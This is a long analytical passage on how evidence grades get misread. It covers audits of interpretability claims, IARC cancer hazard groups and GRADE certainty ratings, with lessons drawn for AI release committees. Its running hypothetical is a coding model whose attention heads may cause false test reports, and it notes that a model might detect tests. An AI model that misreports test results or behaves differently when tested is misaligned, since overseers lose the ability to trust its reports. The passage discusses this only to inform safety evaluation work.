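The first is the pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026). It places each of its 186 claims on a three-rung ladder twice, once for the claim's method and once for its wording. The lowest rung is for claims that one thing correlates with another, the middle rung is for claims that changing one thing changes another, and the top rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case or about the one true mechanism. Ablation reaches the middle rung, but the study's codebook puts the sentence "These heads perform the IOI task" on the top one (IOI is short for indirect object identification). A paper that supports this sentence with ablations therefore has a gap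 of one rung between its method and its wording.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap. The figure falls to 47% if a conventional verb, or the word "the" in "the circuit", doesn't count as a gap on its own. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, did the main grading under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus again, classify the same claims with the same codebook, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The models agreed fairly well on what the methods could show (0.66) and less well on what the wording claimed (0.56). Each model also rated its confidence in its own classifications, and agreement on these ratings was close to chance (0.11).

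The reported share of claims with a gap depended heavily on the grader. It was 34% with DeepSeek V3 and 66% with Mistral Large. Opus's rate also changed with the procedure, from 53.5% in the original interactive sessions to 42% with a fixed prompt. All seven graders are language models that were probably trained on much of the same literature. Human experts might agree with each other more or less than these models did.

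Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures how a reader could interpret the wording, and researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can find the information. One of the papers they used to calibrate the grading had overstated language, but several groups have replicated its findings.

Their codebook also conflicts with the tier scheme on when a component can be called "necessary". Under the codebook, using the word because of an ablation result is an overstatement by one rung. Under the Mechanistic Validity rules, an ablation that clearly beats random controls establishes necessity. A careful grader using the codebook would therefore mark down a sentence that meets the minimum for tier 2.

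The second audit, by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looks more specifically at whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that have to hold before an experiment can support a causal claim. One such assumption is that patching a component doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu picked ten papers from four areas of the field, and a single coder checked them. None had a section that set out its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats.

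Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and again they report no dedicated section in any paper. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has such a section. A measure stood in for assumptions in 19 papers under a strict rule and in 26 under a permissive one. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha is 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code, but it also means that their exact counts deserve little weight.

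Lin and Liu's grade for the indirect object circuit is debatable. They record that Wang and colleagues offered no test that could have proved the claim false, but the circuit could fail the completeness test, and Wang and colleagues reported that it failed the hardest version. Wang and colleagues had also discovered the backup heads, which are a parallel pathway of the kind Lin and Liu worry about. Lin and Liu sensibly recommend that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. A grader could then see which experiments might move the claim to another tier.

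### Controls that remove only the variable

Standard controls, such as the tier scheme's comparison with random components, can also be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes a stricter control that goes through the same procedure as the real test and lacks only the information that the claim is about.

Eftekharizadeh applied this to the question of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models picked that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then used three kinds of evidence to look for signs that the hint influenced the computation behind the explanation.

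- **Attribution.** A few components seemed to carry much of the hint's effect on the explanation. To count as reliable, the effect had to be at least twice its own spread and at least twice what matched random components produced. On a separate set of questions the ratios were 0.57 and 1.85.
- **Transport.** Copying activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a run in which the expert named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named.
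- **Recovery.** In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly, and erasing it had a small but clear effect. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named. Erasing this meaningless direction produced 61–76% of the same effect.

The third result is the most useful for graders because only the scrambled version revealed the problem. The finding would have passed an ordinary control, since the real direction had outperformed a random direction matched to the general shape of the activations.

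A fourth model passed the recovery test on one of its measures. But the real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain the pass. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and didn't adjust the criterion afterwards. Failing a control leaves a claim unestablished but doesn't disprove it, since the hint could still influence the explanation through an untested route.

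### What a reader can infer from the grade

The graders in Joshi and colleagues' study agreed most on what the methods could show, which is also the safest thing to infer from a label. Readers can't infer from a label such as "causally suggestive" that another form of ablation would have given the same result or that another grader would have picked the same tier. If the grader adds "high confidence", that probably reflects the grader more than the claim.

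When tests disagree, a committee should first check whether they measure the same thing. Suppose a developer plans to release the coding model with the twelve heads set to zero. Zero ablation matches that change, so its result should count for more than a better score from mean ablation. If the developer only wants to know whether the heads cause the false reports, the committee should see results from several reasonable methods. If ablating the heads cuts false reports from 40% to 10% under one method but only to 35% under another (invented figures), a label based on the first alone would hide most of the uncertainty.

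The committee should also ask how researchers found the circuit. If they used the same form of ablation to find the circuit and to grade it, the grade probably overstates the circuit's quality, as the benchmark scores of 0.03 and 0.28 suggest. A grade deserves more trust when it holds up under a test that wasn't used in the search, especially if someone else ran that test.

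## Cancer hazard groups read as levels of danger

Even if graders agreed on every label, readers could still mistake a label for a measure of danger. People have made this mistake with the labels of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). IARC reviews chemicals, foods, viruses, occupations and other "agents" that might cause cancer, and groups them by the strength of the evidence that they do. By late 2015 it had classified nearly a thousand agents.

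### How IARC assigns a group

For each review, IARC convenes a working group of experts for about eight days. They assess studies of people and laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA. IARC (2019) defines the grades of evidence in its Preamble, the rules for these reviews. Evidence from people is "sufficient" if studies link the agent to cancer and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding (something else explaining the link, as when heavy meat eaters also smoke more) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the experts can't rule out those other explanations.

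The experts then combine the three kinds of evidence to choose a group. The counts below are for late 2015 and come from *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (Sandman, 2016), an unfinished article by a risk communication expert.

| Group | Label | Usual basis | Examples | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people | Tobacco, asbestos, processed meat | 118 |
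| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence | Red meat, glyphosate | 75 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Mobile phone radiation, aspartame (since 2023) | 288 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | Tea, caffeine | 503 |

For Group 2A, some of the evidence must come from exposed people or from human cells. An agent can be placed in Group 1 without sufficient evidence in people if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people.

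A question-and-answer document from IARC (2015) lists a fifth category, Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Sandman counted one agent in it, the chemical caprolactam. IARC dropped Group 4 when it revised the Preamble in 2019. If thorough studies find no sign that an agent causes cancer, the experts can now add a sentence saying so to its Group 3 evaluation. But Group 3 also contains many agents that researchers have barely studied, so a reader who sees only the group number can't tell which kind an agent is.

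IARC calls the distinction between hazard and risk "fundamental" and states that its groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the risk from particular exposures. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance", though "probably" indicates stronger evidence than "possibly". IARC identifies hazards even when the risk seems low, because many people may be exposed at low levels and exposure is often unknown.

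IARC has not always kept the distinction between hazard and risk clear. Until 2019, the title of its series of reviews referred to "carcinogenic risks". The Preamble also states that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", although IARC leaves the choice of action to governments.

### Bacon and cigarettes

In October 2015, 22 scientists met at IARC to review more than 800 studies of red and processed meat. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results. In 12 of 18 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, people who ate more processed meat had higher rates of colorectal cancer. In an analysis of ten cohort studies, the estimated risk rose by 18% for every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily (95% confidence interval 10% to 28%).

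A majority of the scientists, 15 of the 22 by Sandman's count, put processed meat in Group 1. They put red meat in Group 2A because the evidence from studies of people was weaker, even though the mechanistic evidence was strong for red meat and only moderate for processed meat.

The 18% is an increase on a fairly small risk. Sandman puts the lifetime risk of colorectal cancer in the US at about 4.5%. For someone who eats 50 grams of processed meat every day, this becomes

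4.5% × 1.18 ≈ 5.3%,

or about 8 extra cases per 1,000 people. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly 5 to 13. (The 4.5% already includes people who eat processed meat, so the risk for someone who eats none is probably a little lower.) Smoking, by Sandman's figures, raises the lifetime risk of lung cancer by 1,500% to 3,000%. If a non-smoker's risk were 1%, a smoker's would be 16% to 31%, which is 150 to 300 extra cases per 1,000.

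Some writers treated processed meat and tobacco as equally dangerous because both were in Group 1. The fact-checking site Science Feedback (2018) reviewed an anonymous article headlined "World Health Organization Officially Declares Bacon is as Harmful as Cigarettes". The Irish Times reported WHO's complaint that people had misinterpreted the findings, but in the same story it placed bacon in the "same category of cancer risk" as tobacco and asbestos.

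It's unclear how common such errors were. Sandman found no news stories that got the key facts flatly wrong, and found that more reporters criticised the announcement as misleading than seemed to have been misled by it. Sandman didn't survey readers, but still thinks, as an expert, that any story that opens with WHO announcing that processed meat causes cancer will make the risk seem large.

Sandman puts much of the blame on IARC's press release, which gave the 18% figure without the underlying 4.5% or any comparison with smoking. An IARC official did call the individual risk small in the release, but the explanation of hazard and risk was in a separate document that reporters had to click through to. Sandman suspects that IARC wanted the risk to sound bigger than it is, but careless writing could just as easily explain the release.

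Journalists can also make a group seem alarming or harmless by choosing which of its members to mention. When IARC put mobile phone radiation in Group 2B in 2011, newspapers could compare phones with the pesticide DDT or with coffee, both also in that group. The website Understanding Uncertainty describes how newspapers picked the examples that suited their angle.

WHO's question-and-answer page *Cancer* (2015) compares processed meat with smoking. It says that putting hazards in the same group "does NOT mean that they are all equally dangerous". It also cites estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, while tobacco causes about 1 million, roughly 30 times as many. These totals depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat as well as on the danger to each person.

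The page is dated 26 October, the same day as IARC's announcement, but queries kept coming. Three days later WHO clarified that IARC had not asked people to stop eating processed meat (MercoPress, 2015). WHO also tweeted that the risks were "vastly different" from those of cigarettes and asbestos, which have no safe level of exposure. The Irish Farmers Journal wrongly took this to mean that processed meat does have a safe level. According to WHO's own page, the data did not allow a conclusion either way.

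### Glyphosate in court

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, then the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. It found limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has consistently concluded that glyphosate is not a carcinogen. The European Food Safety Authority also found in 2015 that it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard.

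IARC and EPA disagree about the cancer hazard of glyphosate itself, not just the risk, partly because they used different evidence. IARC used published studies, including some on commercial weedkiller mixtures, while EPA also used unpublished company studies and concentrated on pure glyphosate. Safety teams that grade a mechanistic claim from different sets of experiments could disagree for the same reason.

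California also draws on IARC's classifications for its list of carcinogens, and it added glyphosate to the list in 2017. The state requires warnings for listed substances, but a federal appeals court blocked the glyphosate warning in 2023 on free-speech grounds.

Thousands of Roundup users with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued the manufacturer. Schachtman (2026), a critic of IARC, argues that its classifications have sparked mass lawsuits of this kind. The classifications can't settle these cases, because they concern whether a product can cause cancer, and a court has to decide whether it caused one particular person's cancer. Someone can be sure that processed meat causes cancer and still think it probably didn't cause a particular patient's. Among people who eat 50 grams a day, about 118 get colorectal cancer for every 100 who would have got it anyway, so the chance that the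 meat caused any one of those cancers is about 18/118, or 15%. This assumes that the meat causes extra cancers and doesn't just bring forward ones that would have happened later.

A Missouri court awarded $1.25 million to a man named Durnell, who blamed two decades of exposure to Roundup for his cancer. On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against him by 7 votes to 2. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal law bars claims that a pesticide label should have carried a cancer warning if EPA approved the label without one. In her dissent, quoted by News From The States, Justice Jackson objected that this leaves Durnell "without a remedy".

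On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement under which Bayer, which owns Roundup's maker Monsanto, will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that it covers people who are already ill and people diagnosed later. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (Martin, 2026) reports that the settlement was still open to appeal on 1 December.

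The Supreme Court ruled on who controls pesticide labels, and Bayer settled while denying that Roundup causes cancer, so neither the ruling nor the settlement shows whether IARC was right.

### A label and a limit for aspartame

In July 2023 IARC put the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. The same day, a joint expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization kept the acceptable daily intake of aspartame at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or 9 to 14 cans of a diet drink with 200 to 300 milligrams per can, if the person has no other source.

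The limit is much more useful to a consumer than the label. A parent can apply the limit to a child of 20 kilograms, who would reach it at about three or four cans, while "possibly carcinogenic" is the same for everyone. The label is still useful to someone deciding whether to fund further research on aspartame, who would want to know that the evidence of a link to cancer is weak but not absent.

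### What experiments have measured

Headlines show that some writers misread the groups. A few surveys and experiments have measured more directly how many readers misread them.

Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, tested whether people interpret the labels as probabilities. They told 76 graduate students in health management that scientists had classified a chemical as a "possible" or "probable" human carcinogen. Each student rated both classifications on a scale from 0% (definitely doesn't cause cancer in humans) to 100% (definitely does), and half saw "possible" first.

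Students rated "possible" at 43% on average, whichever word they rated first. "Probable" averaged 60% among students who rated it first and 70% among those who had just rated "possible", so their interpretation of the word depended partly on the order. Individual ratings also varied widely. Only three students rated "possible" between 31% and 49%, and 11 of the 76 rated "probable" no higher than "possible". Because the survey asked for a number, it can't show whether people would think of one unprompted.

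*Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi, 2014) reports a larger survey on how people understand the size of a risk. In the survey, 2,013 students at the University of Innsbruck were shown an extract from IARC's 2011 press release on mobile phones. The extract mentioned a study in which the heaviest users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a type of brain cancer. Most of the students thought this meant that 4 in 10 people would get cancer. The release didn't give the normal rate of the disease, so the researchers counted "a number greater than 0" as the correct answer. Only about 10% of the students picked it.

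That answer is odd, and some students may have avoided it because it looked like a trick. But "4 in 10" is far off, since glioma affects about 4.7 in 100,000 adults a year and a 40% increase would add about 1.9 cases per 100,000. The students were volunteers from a university of 27,000, and people in general might do better or worse. The survey also measures how people read percentages more than how they read "possibly carcinogenic". EMF Refugee's *Comments on "Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields"* (2014), a blog post that attacks the paper as a polemic against IARC, still agrees that most laypeople don't understand either phrase.

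An explanation next to the label may not help much. Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, randomly assigned people to read different versions of IARC's press release on mobile phones and cancer: the original, one with added text presenting it as a risk assessment, or one with added text presenting it as the identification of a hazard. The hazard text reduced the number of people who thought IARC had assessed the risk, but it didn't make readers see phones as less risky.

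Across all the groups, people who believed that IARC had only identified a hazard perceived lower risks. Freudenstein and colleagues infer that it is important for people to understand the difference between a hazard and a risk. But the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried about phones may find it easier to believe that IARC wasn't describing a risk.

Readers also apply a label to things IARC did not review. The Australian radiation safety agency's page *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* describes an experiment on how people understood IARC's finding about radiofrequency fields. People who strongly believed that the finding generalised saw more risk in every source tested except mobile phones. A reader who applies a circuit finding to an untested model makes much the same error.

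None of these studies asked people to compare two agents from the same group. The evidence that people believe bacon is as dangerous as smoking, the best-known misreading of IARC's labels, therefore comes from media examples. There is better evidence that people assign very different probabilities to the words in the labels and misunderstand relative risk.

### The dispute over hazard-only labels

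Some toxicologists think IARC should stop classifying hazards separately from risk. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) call such schemes "outmoded" because they put agents of very different potency together. Processed meat, for example, is in Group 1 with mustard gas. The toxicologists argue that this grouping causes needless health scares and costs, and that agencies should consider potency and exposure along with hazard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, adds that regulators, courts and the public have treated IARC's groups as evidence of real-world danger.

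Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), a group of more than a hundred scientists, defend IARC's programme. They examined complaints that its experts are biased or overlook weaknesses in studies and found them unconvincing. They argue that disagreement with some classifications doesn't show that the process is broken. Their defence is mostly about how IARC evaluates evidence. Readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from a label even if the experts weighed the evidence perfectly.

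A better defence is that people have to identify a hazard before they can assess its risk, and that exposure data are often missing. Early identification can also prompt useful action. After IARC put tanning beds in Group 1 in 2009, governments restricted or banned them, and a later meta-analysis found that indoor tanning declined.

Boobis and colleagues are probably right that a hazard group alone is a poor way to inform the public. This is mainly a reason to publish a risk estimate with it where one exists, as happened with aspartame. It's a weaker reason to stop grading the evidence, because if an agent may not cause cancer at all, a risk estimate without the grade would also be misleading.

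### From carcinogens to circuits

Similarly, a committee can't infer how often a harmful behaviour occurs from how well its mechanism is established. Even if researchers proved that the twelve heads in the coding model cause its false test reports, the committee would still need to know the rate of false reports in realistic use, the number of sessions and the harm each false report could do.

The comparison with cancer fails partly because a developer can often measure how often a model shows a behaviour by running it on thousands of realistic tasks, while cancer researchers may have to follow people for decades. Developers therefore have less excuse for giving a committee a label without a rate. But a low measured rate shouldn't reassure the committee much if the behaviour may depend on a rare trigger or the model may be able to detect tests.

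Cancer classifications and interpretability findings also rest on different kinds of evidence. IARC usually relies on studies of people exposed in ordinary life, so its reviews often contain some information about actual risk even though the group label leaves it out. But the evidence for a circuit may come entirely from artificial prompts that no user would type.

IARC's labels also nearly always concern possible harm, so people who read too much into them tend to be too cautious. But tier labels can apply to reassuring claims as well, such as the claim that a certain circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Reading too much into the label on a claim like that is reckless.

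## GRADE certainty ratings read as verdicts on treatments

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how far a doctor choosing a treatment can trust an estimate of how much it helps, whereas IARC grades the evidence that something can cause cancer. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 110 professional organisations have endorsed GRADE. The five-tier scheme for mechanistic claims resembles GRADE, but GRADE is old enough that researchers have tested whether its ratings predict anything.

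### How a body of evidence gets its rating

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Each rating covers all the studies of one outcome, such as a drug's effect on deaths, so one treatment can have several ratings. In 2025 a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University set out the essentials of the system, called Core GRADE, in seven articles in the medical journal BMJ.

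Evidence from randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, starts at high certainty, while evidence from studies without randomisation starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and that statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference.

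BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons to lower a rating:

- risk of bias: flaws in the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they got
- imprecision: too little data to pin down the effect
- inconsistency: results that differ from study to study
- indirectness: patients, treatments or outcomes that don't quite match the question
- publication bias: missing studies, often because nobody published disappointing results

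Raters can also raise a rating if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The starting level has exceptions. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy, with no comparison group, and found intestinal perforations in 0.85 per 1,000. Perforations hardly ever happen without a procedure, so Guyatt and colleagues count this as high-certainty evidence of harm.

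The rules also leave a lot to judgement. One review team treated a trial as biased if it failed a single item on a checklist, another required two failures out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think requiring more than two failures would be questionable, but they admit that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

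### One rating worked through

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A rater therefore has to choose a threshold first. The threshold can be zero, if the question is whether the treatment has any effect, or the smallest effect that patients would consider important.

Their main example is a review of trials that gave corticosteroids to people with pneumonia. The drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. If the trials have no other weaknesses, the same results can be rated high or moderate certainty, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the rating is high because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. If patients would consider a reduction important only if it were at least 10 deaths per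 1,000, the rating drops to moderate because the interval includes smaller effects. With a threshold of 5, the rating is high again because the whole interval is above 5.

A reader who takes "moderate" to mean roughly even odds would badly underestimate the evidence here. If the error in the estimate follows a bell curve and the reader had no earlier opinion about the drugs, there is about a 95% chance that the drugs prevent more than 10 deaths per 1,000. Under this rule, the rating drops whenever that chance is below 97.5%.

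The second example compares a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The reduced dose prevented an estimated 21 deaths per 1,000, but the interval runs from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. That range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the rating drops two levels to low. The chance of an important benefit is about two in three, according to a rough version of the same calculation.

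GRADE recommends a standard wording for each level of certainty in the evidence. Reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome at high certainty, "likely improves" it at moderate certainty (many reviews use "probably"), and "may improve" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, they write that they are very uncertain. If the estimated effect is tiny, they use the same words with "little to no benefit", so a reader has to track both the size of the effect and the confidence in it.

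Guyatt and colleagues also use the wording to help set the rating. Raters who can't decide whether to drop one level or two can ask whether "likely" or "may" would give their audience the right message. This probably makes the summaries more sensible, but the wording then partly determines the rating and can't serve as an independent check on it.

### Low certainty read as "does not work"

Low certainty means the true effect could be quite different from the estimate, in either direction. A doctor who reads it as "does not work" would reject the reduced dose for vasculitis, although the best estimate is that it saves 21 lives per 1,000.

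The best-known dispute over such a reading is about masks. In January 2023 Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues updated their Cochrane review of 78 randomised trials of masks, hand-washing and other physical measures against respiratory viruses. Cochrane is a network that produces systematic reviews, which collect and combine the research on a question. Its *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow...* contains the review's abstract and a summary for the public.

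The abstract states that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to how many people catch a flu-like or Covid-like illness. In nine trials with 276,917 participants, the groups asked to wear masks had 0.95 times the other groups' risk of these illnesses (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the risk ratio was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The abstract rates both results as moderate certainty.

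Many commentators said the review had shown that "masks don't work". Within weeks, the Florida Department of Health (2023) put it in the papers for a committee meeting whose agenda included masks for schoolchildren.

In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (March 2023), Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the commentators' reading "inaccurate and misleading" and described the results as inconclusive. The trials had tested whether encouraging people to wear masks slows the spread of viruses, and many people ignored the encouragement. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of the encouraged group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the comparison group.

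That difference is small enough to hide a useful effect. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 20% (an invented figure) and did nothing for anyone else, the average risk would be 91.5% of the unmasked risk in the encouraged group and 97.3% in the other, a ratio of 0.94. A trial like this one would therefore show only a 6% reduction, and the review's interval for flu-like illness includes both 6% and zero.

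The review's wording also contributed to the misreading. The abstract makes a claim about wearing masks rather than about encouraging people to wear them, and readers could easily turn "probably makes little or no difference" into "don't work". The wording was also inconsistent. For flu-like illness, the abstract says "probably" where the public summary says "may", and the summary's headline message is "We are uncertain". In GRADE's standard wording, these phrases would suggest moderate, low and very low certainty, respectively.

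Cochrane apologised for the headline message and asked the review team to change the summary and abstract. In June 2024 it dropped the request because it had decided that the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity.

The moderate rating for confirmed infections is debatable. If 5% of people would catch a confirmed infection without masks, the interval runs from 14 fewer infections per 1,000 to 21 more. When the threshold for an important difference is 10 per 1,000, that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so a rater who followed Core GRADE would probably choose low. If only 1% would catch an infection, the interval runs from about 3 fewer to 4 more, which is no reason to lower the rating. The abstract doesn't give these absolute figures for masks, so its readers can't tell which case applies.

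The mask estimates were close to zero and the abstract rated them moderate certainty, so the dispute over them is not purely a case of mistaking low certainty for no effect. The same review has clearer examples in its comparison of N95 respirators, which fit more tightly, with ordinary medical masks. The estimated risk of flu-like illness was 18% lower with N95s, with low certainty, and the estimated risk of respiratory illness more broadly was 30% lower, with very low certainty. The 30% reduction is the largest benefit in the abstract, but anyone who ranked the results by certainty alone would put it near the bottom.

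Readers can misread interpretability findings in the same way. Having only weak evidence that a safeguard depends on certain attention heads doesn't show that it depends on something else.

### Certainty read as strength of advice

GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A recommendation is strong if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, and conditional, or weak, if the balance is less clear. According to BMJ Best Practice, a strong recommendation suggests that all or nearly all patients would choose the treatment. A recommendation can be conditional even when the certainty of the evidence is high. For example, if trials show with high certainty that a drug adds two weeks of life and causes severe nausea, some patients will want it and others won't.

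*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence only in special circumstances. WHO adopted GRADE in 2007, but its panels often made strong recommendations on such evidence anyway. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of 289 strong recommendations, 95 rested on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low-certainty evidence, 55% in total.

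Some of these had a good explanation. Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) reviewed all 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. They judged that 25 fitted GRADE's exceptions, 29 were statements of good practice, and 33 rested on evidence that the panel should have rated moderate or high. They judged that the other 73, about a quarter of all the strong recommendations, should have been conditional. Some of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE. They were checking whether WHO followed GRADE's rules, not whether patients came to harm.

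The exceptions cover five situations. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes them as cases in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. One is an emergency in which a treatment may save the patient's life. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* gives the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. Doctors should give plasma or vitamin K despite the poor evidence for them, because waiting for better evidence could be fatal.

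The same distinction matters in the dispute over gender-affirming care. In August 2025, Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster issued a statement about the use of low-certainty reviews to justify restricting that care, and critics replied. A certainty rating can't settle whether such restrictions are right, because that also depends on values and on who should decide.

A release committee could borrow GRADE's separate ratings for evidence and recommendations. Suppose there is weak evidence that switching off the twelve heads in the coding model reduces false test reports. If switching them off has no downside, the committee could strongly recommend it. The same evidence would not justify dropping other checks on the model's test reports, because the committee would greatly regret dropping them if the finding turned out to be wrong. But a second rating doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The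 WHO panels had separate ratings, written guidance and expert members, and they still often broke the rules.

### Whether raters agree

GRADE makes raters more consistent. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, trained 10 research methods students and 15 members of the GRADE working group, then had each of them rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using the GRADE criteria. Reliability (1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group members.

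The raters saw the same evidence both times, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look, but the improvement was large. The experts' first impressions agreed no better than the students' did. With four raters instead of two, reliability rose to 0.84 for the students and 0.79 for the experts. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint rating after discussion didn't improve reliability. An organisation that wants more consistent grades should therefore add independent graders before it adds discussions between them.

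*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity of the evidence* reports that experienced reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same studies, especially complex ones. The evidence for claims about circuits is likely to be complex too, since researchers can ablate the same attention heads in several ways and get different answers.

### Whether ratings predict later results

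Raters can agree and all be wrong. A better test is whether estimates with high ratings stay stable as new studies are published. Researchers use stability as a substitute for comparing estimates with the true effect of a treatment, which they rarely know.

In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) surveyed 244 people who produce or use systematic reviews. For each GRADE rating, participants gave the minimum probability that new studies would leave the estimate substantially unchanged. The averages were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low, and the researchers had set very low at 0%. Producers and users gave similar answers, but all of them already worked with such reviews. A journalist or a patient might give very different figures.

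Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, compared these expectations with what happened. From 37 Cochrane reports whose evidence had ended up rated high, they prepared 160 documents, each containing only part of the evidence, in the order the studies had appeared. Professional reviewers at seven centres in Austria, Canada and the US rated the documents using a US agency's version of GRADE, and the researchers checked whether later studies had changed the estimates.

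Only 71% to 76% of the estimates with a high rating remained stable, depending on how strictly the researchers defined stability, while survey participants expected at least 86%. Of the estimates with the lowest rating, 54% remained stable even under the strictest definition, though participants expected at most 33%. Estimates with a moderate rating remained stable about as often as participants expected.

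The ratings were also poor at distinguishing stable estimates from unstable ones. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure of how often an estimate that stayed the same had a better rating than one that changed. A perfect system would score 1 and a coin flip 0.5.

These results look worse for GRADE than they are. Reviewers gave only 17 documents a high rating, so 71% and 76% represent 12 and 13 estimates, and 15 would have met expectations. The choice of reports matters more than the small sample, because Gartlehner and colleagues used only topics where the evidence eventually became strong, and early estimates on such topics may have been unusually good. If they had included topics where the evidence stayed contradictory, more of the low-rated estimates would probably have changed.

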